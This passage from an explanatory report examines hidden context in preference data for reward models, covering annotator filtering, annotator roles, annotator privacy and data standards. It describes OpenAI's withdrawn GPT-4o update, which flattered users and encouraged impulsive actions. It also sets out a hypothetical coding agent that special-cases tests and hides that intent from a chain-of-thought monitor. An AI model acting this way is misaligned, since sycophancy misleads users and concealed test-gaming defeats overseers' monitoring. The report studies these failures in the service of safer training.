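A written reason can fill this gap. An annotator who writes "better for a clinician" states an assumption that is missing from the label alone. Nvidia's researchers also used Llama 3.1 70B to test whether the reasons improve a reward model. A model trained to write a justification before naming the better answer scored 88.1 per cent on Reward Bench, compared with 90.0 per cent for a model trained only to name the better answer and 91.5 per cent for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. The reasons may therefore be more useful for auditing the data than as training text.

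For both datasets, Nvidia kept only the three annotations per pair that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. In HelpSteer2-Preference, this filtering raised agreement, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa, from 0.489 to 0.843. Dropping pairs with an average preference near zero then raised it to 0.878. The two steps removed about 30 per cent of the tasks.

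The higher figure is partly a result of the filtering. Suppose four annotators rate a pair −2, −2, −1 and 3, where negative numbers favour the first answer. The filter discards the 3 and keeps a pair that looks almost unanimous. If the fourth annotator was the only one to notice that the question came from a doctor, the filter has removed the evidence that context mattered. *HelpSteer3-Preference* attributes large disagreements to subjective tasks or to annotators who overlooked something, but missing context could also cause them.

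### Guidelines written for each pair

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used language models to write a description of each pair, including the qualities a user would want and a guideline for that comparison. People checked 500 of these descriptions and rated the guidelines above 4 out of 5 on average. In the human-labelled part of the data, annotators corrected the descriptions and then made the final choice. They had to use a search engine to check factual claims and have a language model run any code whose correctness mattered.

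The reward model receives the conversation and the answer but not the guideline, so any assumption the guideline adds about the user becomes hidden context.

The language models also wrote the guidelines from existing pairs of chosen and rejected answers. If their prompt showed which answer was chosen, they could have written a guideline to justify that label, as GPT-4 could when it received the votes from Chatbot Arena. Human correction reduces this risk only for the pairs that people checked.

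Other open pipelines build many of their preference pairs without annotators. For Olmo 3 (2025), the Allen Institute for AI built pairs by treating a large model's answer as better than a much smaller model's. This is cheap, but nobody examines the pairs, so nobody can report missing information. If the large model convincingly invents the contents of a missing file, its answer still counts as better.

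### Whose judgement a label records

Even a complete record can be hard to interpret if annotators don't know whose standard to apply. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can have.

- **Extension:** annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves.
- **Evidence:** annotators provide information about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive.
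- **Authority:** annotators help to decide how the system should behave because they represent the wider population.

How a designer responds to a disagreement with an annotator depends on the annotator's role. Under extension, the designer can overrule the label, because the aim was to reproduce the designer's own judgement. Under evidence, the disagreement is a reason for the designer to reconsider. Under authority, the designer has a reason to follow the annotators even if unpersuaded.

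Coyne classifies InstructGPT as a case of extension. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the labelling instructions, settled hard cases in a shared chat room and screened prospective labellers for agreement with the researchers' judgements.

Coyne derives requirements for choosing, instructing and checking annotators, and for combining their labels. The table shows what a team would have to record to meet them.

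| Role | What the label tells the team | What the team needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | How the designers would judge the answer | The guidelines in force, later rulings on hard cases, and the designers' own labels for a test sample |
| Evidence about facts | Whether the answer is correct | Relevant qualifications, and what the annotator saw or looked up |
| Evidence about a community's views | How opinion divides | How the team chose the annotators, and every vote |
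| Authority | What a representative group decided | How the team chose the group, the question it put to them, every vote, the counting rule, and any decision the designers overruled |

InstructGPT's chat-room answers were therefore effectively part of its guidelines. If a team deletes such answers, an auditor can't tell whether an odd label is a mistake or follows one of them.

Whether an example is sufficient also depends on the annotator's role. Under extension, it should let a competent annotator tell what the designers want. Under authority, no correct choice exists before the group decides, so the team should ask whether the group had enough information to make an informed decision. High agreement is a sensible target for extension and for facts, but a poor one when the labels are supposed to show how opinion divides.

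Labels can also depend on hidden context when annotators' roles are unclear. OpenAI asked labelers to ensure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", without saying whose idea of harmlessness to use. Coyne argues that some annotators may then follow company policy, others their own view and others what they think the public believes. He suggests this may partly explain low agreement between annotators, but he does not test it.

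Coyne mainly recommends splitting judgements into separate dimensions and collecting each one in the way that suits it. The colchicine pair involves at least two dimensions, the accuracy of the dose and the style of the answer. Accuracy is a factual question, so annotators need medical knowledge to judge it. Coyne generally leaves style to the designers, but a layperson may misunderstand a technical answer about a dangerous drug, so here the designers also need evidence about what readers understand.

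Separate pipelines cost more, and the team still has to decide how much weight to give each dimension. Coyne acknowledges that his proposal does not answer this question, and he offers no experiment comparing separate pipelines with a single one.

### The privacy cost of keeping more information

Tracking which labels came from the same person helps a team estimate how much preferences vary, but it also creates a record of that person's opinions. This record can be sensitive when the prompts concern politics, religion or health. Under European data-protection law, it is still personal data if the team replaces names with codes but keeps the key.

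Publishing background information about annotators makes them easier to identify. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives annotators' countries only as overall shares, with Tajikistan making up 0.1 per cent of the multilingual group. Attaching a country to every label could narrow some labels down to very few people, and written reasons could narrow them further by revealing a person's writing style.

Most of the checks in earlier sections don't need annotators' names. A random code for each annotator is enough to link repeated ratings or pairs of comparisons. A team can use new codes for each project, store the key linking codes to names separately, and delete it after paying annotators and correcting errors. It should collect traits such as age or profession only if it has a specific use for them.

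Protecting users' privacy can conflict with keeping the context needed to judge a response. A patient's age, for example, can determine the right dose, but it can also help identify the patient. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* team used a language model to search about 40 million preference pairs for personal information, and it flagged 28,197. Among the more sensitive cases, over 93 per cent contained indirect identifiers, such as age, gender or a birth date, rather than details that directly identified someone.

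The team then removed or replaced the personal details in the more sensitive pairs and found that its reward models still chose correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. This suggests that few of those pairs depended on the details. However, the models may have trained on many of the same pairs, and the result doesn't show that removing details is safe in other datasets. Replacing "born on 3 May 1941" with "aged 84" would often protect the person while keeping the information a judge needs.

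### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI's GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A click records whether a user liked one answer at that moment. It does not record the reason, whether the answer was true, whether the user would have preferred another answer, or what happened after the user acted on it. Users who didn't click left no record. OpenAI's first announcement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says the model became sycophantic because the company focused too much on short-term feedback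 and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time.

The clicks contain better information than ordinary labels in one respect, because the person who clicks wrote the prompt and knows their own situation, which a hired annotator has to guess. But users can't know in advance whether advice will turn out well, and they may like an answer because it agrees with them.

Missing information explains only part of the failure. According to OpenAI, the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the main signal gives a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the clicks give them 0.3 and 0.8. If the two scores are simply added, the flattering answer gets the higher total, 1.4 against 1.3.

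| Weight on clicks | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.70 |

Both rows contain the same information and differ only in their weights. Adding context to the clicks could make matters worse, because a reward model with more information about each user could predict more accurately which flattery would please them. OpenAI also reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes increased sycophancy, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect.

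The tests before launch had a similar gap, since none of the launch evaluations measured sycophancy. A small user trial relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it recorded much the same kind of approval that the new reward encouraged. Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave this too little weight and launched the model because the trial users liked it.

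OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't publish the weights or compare the update with a version trained without the clicks, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. It has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. OpenAI also noted in its first announcement that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Better feedback about the average user would not solve this problem, because users' preferences differ.

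### Withholding the chain of thought from graders

A grader sometimes works better without information that the team has. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI describes a practice of withholding the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts) from automated graders during reinforcement learning.

The purpose is to keep that reasoning useful for monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the chain of thought may reveal things that training rewards a model for leaving out of its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. A separate monitor can read the reasoning and flag suspicious cases for blocking or review.

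Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug or write code that passes the test without fixing it. If the agent writes "I will special-case the test" and the grader penalises that sentence, the agent can recover the reward by fixing the bug or by cheating without writing the sentence. If the bug is hard to fix, training may favour cheating without saying so, and the monitor would then miss the warning that the sentence gave.

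OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict the properties of an agent's behaviour that are of interest. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully.

Keeping a model's chain of thought away from graders takes care. OpenAI found that graders had accidentally seen it during some of the training of recent models. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

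Withholding the chain of thought is compatible with the reward-model test if the team wants to reward only the answer and the actions, because the grader then has everything the intended judgement depends on. However, a grader that can't see the reasoning can reward a right answer reached through wrong reasoning, as happened with the unanswerable maths problems, and can miss failures that the agent hides.

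A team can limit this drawback by giving the grader more evidence about the actions, such as the files an agent changed, the commands it ran and the test results. It can also keep the chain of thought in the log for a monitor whose verdicts don't affect the reward. The mechanical checks should then look for required fields that are missing from the grader's input and excluded fields that appear in it.

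### What the written standards ask for

Four documents set expectations for describing or governing training data. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), lists questions for dataset creators to answer. ISO/IEC 5259 is a series of international standards on data quality for analytics and machine learning. Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act sets legal requirements for some training data, and the European Commission's 2025 template sets out how developers should summarise their training content for the public.

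| Document | Whom it binds | Completeness or fitness for purpose | Does it require a check for sufficient context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | Nobody, unless a publisher, employer or client requires it | Asks whether information is missing from individual records, and why | No, but an answer could report one |
| ISO/IEC 5259 | Organisations that adopt it or agree to it in a contract | Offers measures of completeness and relevance, and a process for setting quality requirements | No, but an organisation could set one as a requirement |
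| AI Act, Article 10 | Providers of high-risk AI systems trained with data | Data must be relevant and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose | Not by name, but it requires providers to identify relevant gaps |
| EU training-content template | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Asks mainly about the types and sources of data | No |

The datasheet question about missing information is the most direct of these. The datasheet also covers whether the dataset depends on outside material and whether its creators saved the raw data. But the question about missing information excludes anything the creators removed on purpose, and they answer it with a description instead of a measurement. A creator who has never considered recording the asker's profession could truthfully report that every field is full.

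Measures of completeness that count empty fields have the same weakness. The earlier example dataset, in which only 73 per cent of pairs pass with the reward model's inputs, would still count as 100 per cent complete if every record had a prompt, two answers and a label. ISO/IEC 5259 lets an organisation set its own quality requirements, so a team could require a minimum share of sufficient pairs, but it would have to define sufficiency and work out how to measure it.

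The Commission's template covers data from all stages of training, including alignment, so it covers preference data. Developers have to describe their data sources in general terms, including user data and synthetic data. A reader could learn from this description that a model was trained on users' clicks, but not what information was missing from each click.

Article 10 goes furthest, requiring providers to state their assumptions about what the data should measure and represent, identify gaps that would prevent them from complying with the law, and work out how to address those gaps. It also covers labelling and other data preparation. Preference pairs fit the Act's definition of training data most clearly when a team trains the policy on them directly, as in DPO. Their status is less clear when they are used to train a separate reward model, because the finished system may not include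 that model.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is not automatically a high-risk system.

Because Article 10 ties completeness to the intended purpose, a dataset could be adequate for one product but not for another. Colchicine pairs that omit the asker's profession could be complete enough for a dosing assistant that only hospital doctors can use, if the annotators labelled them with doctors in mind. For an assistant that also serves patients, the missing profession is a gap that the provider would have good reason to identify and address.
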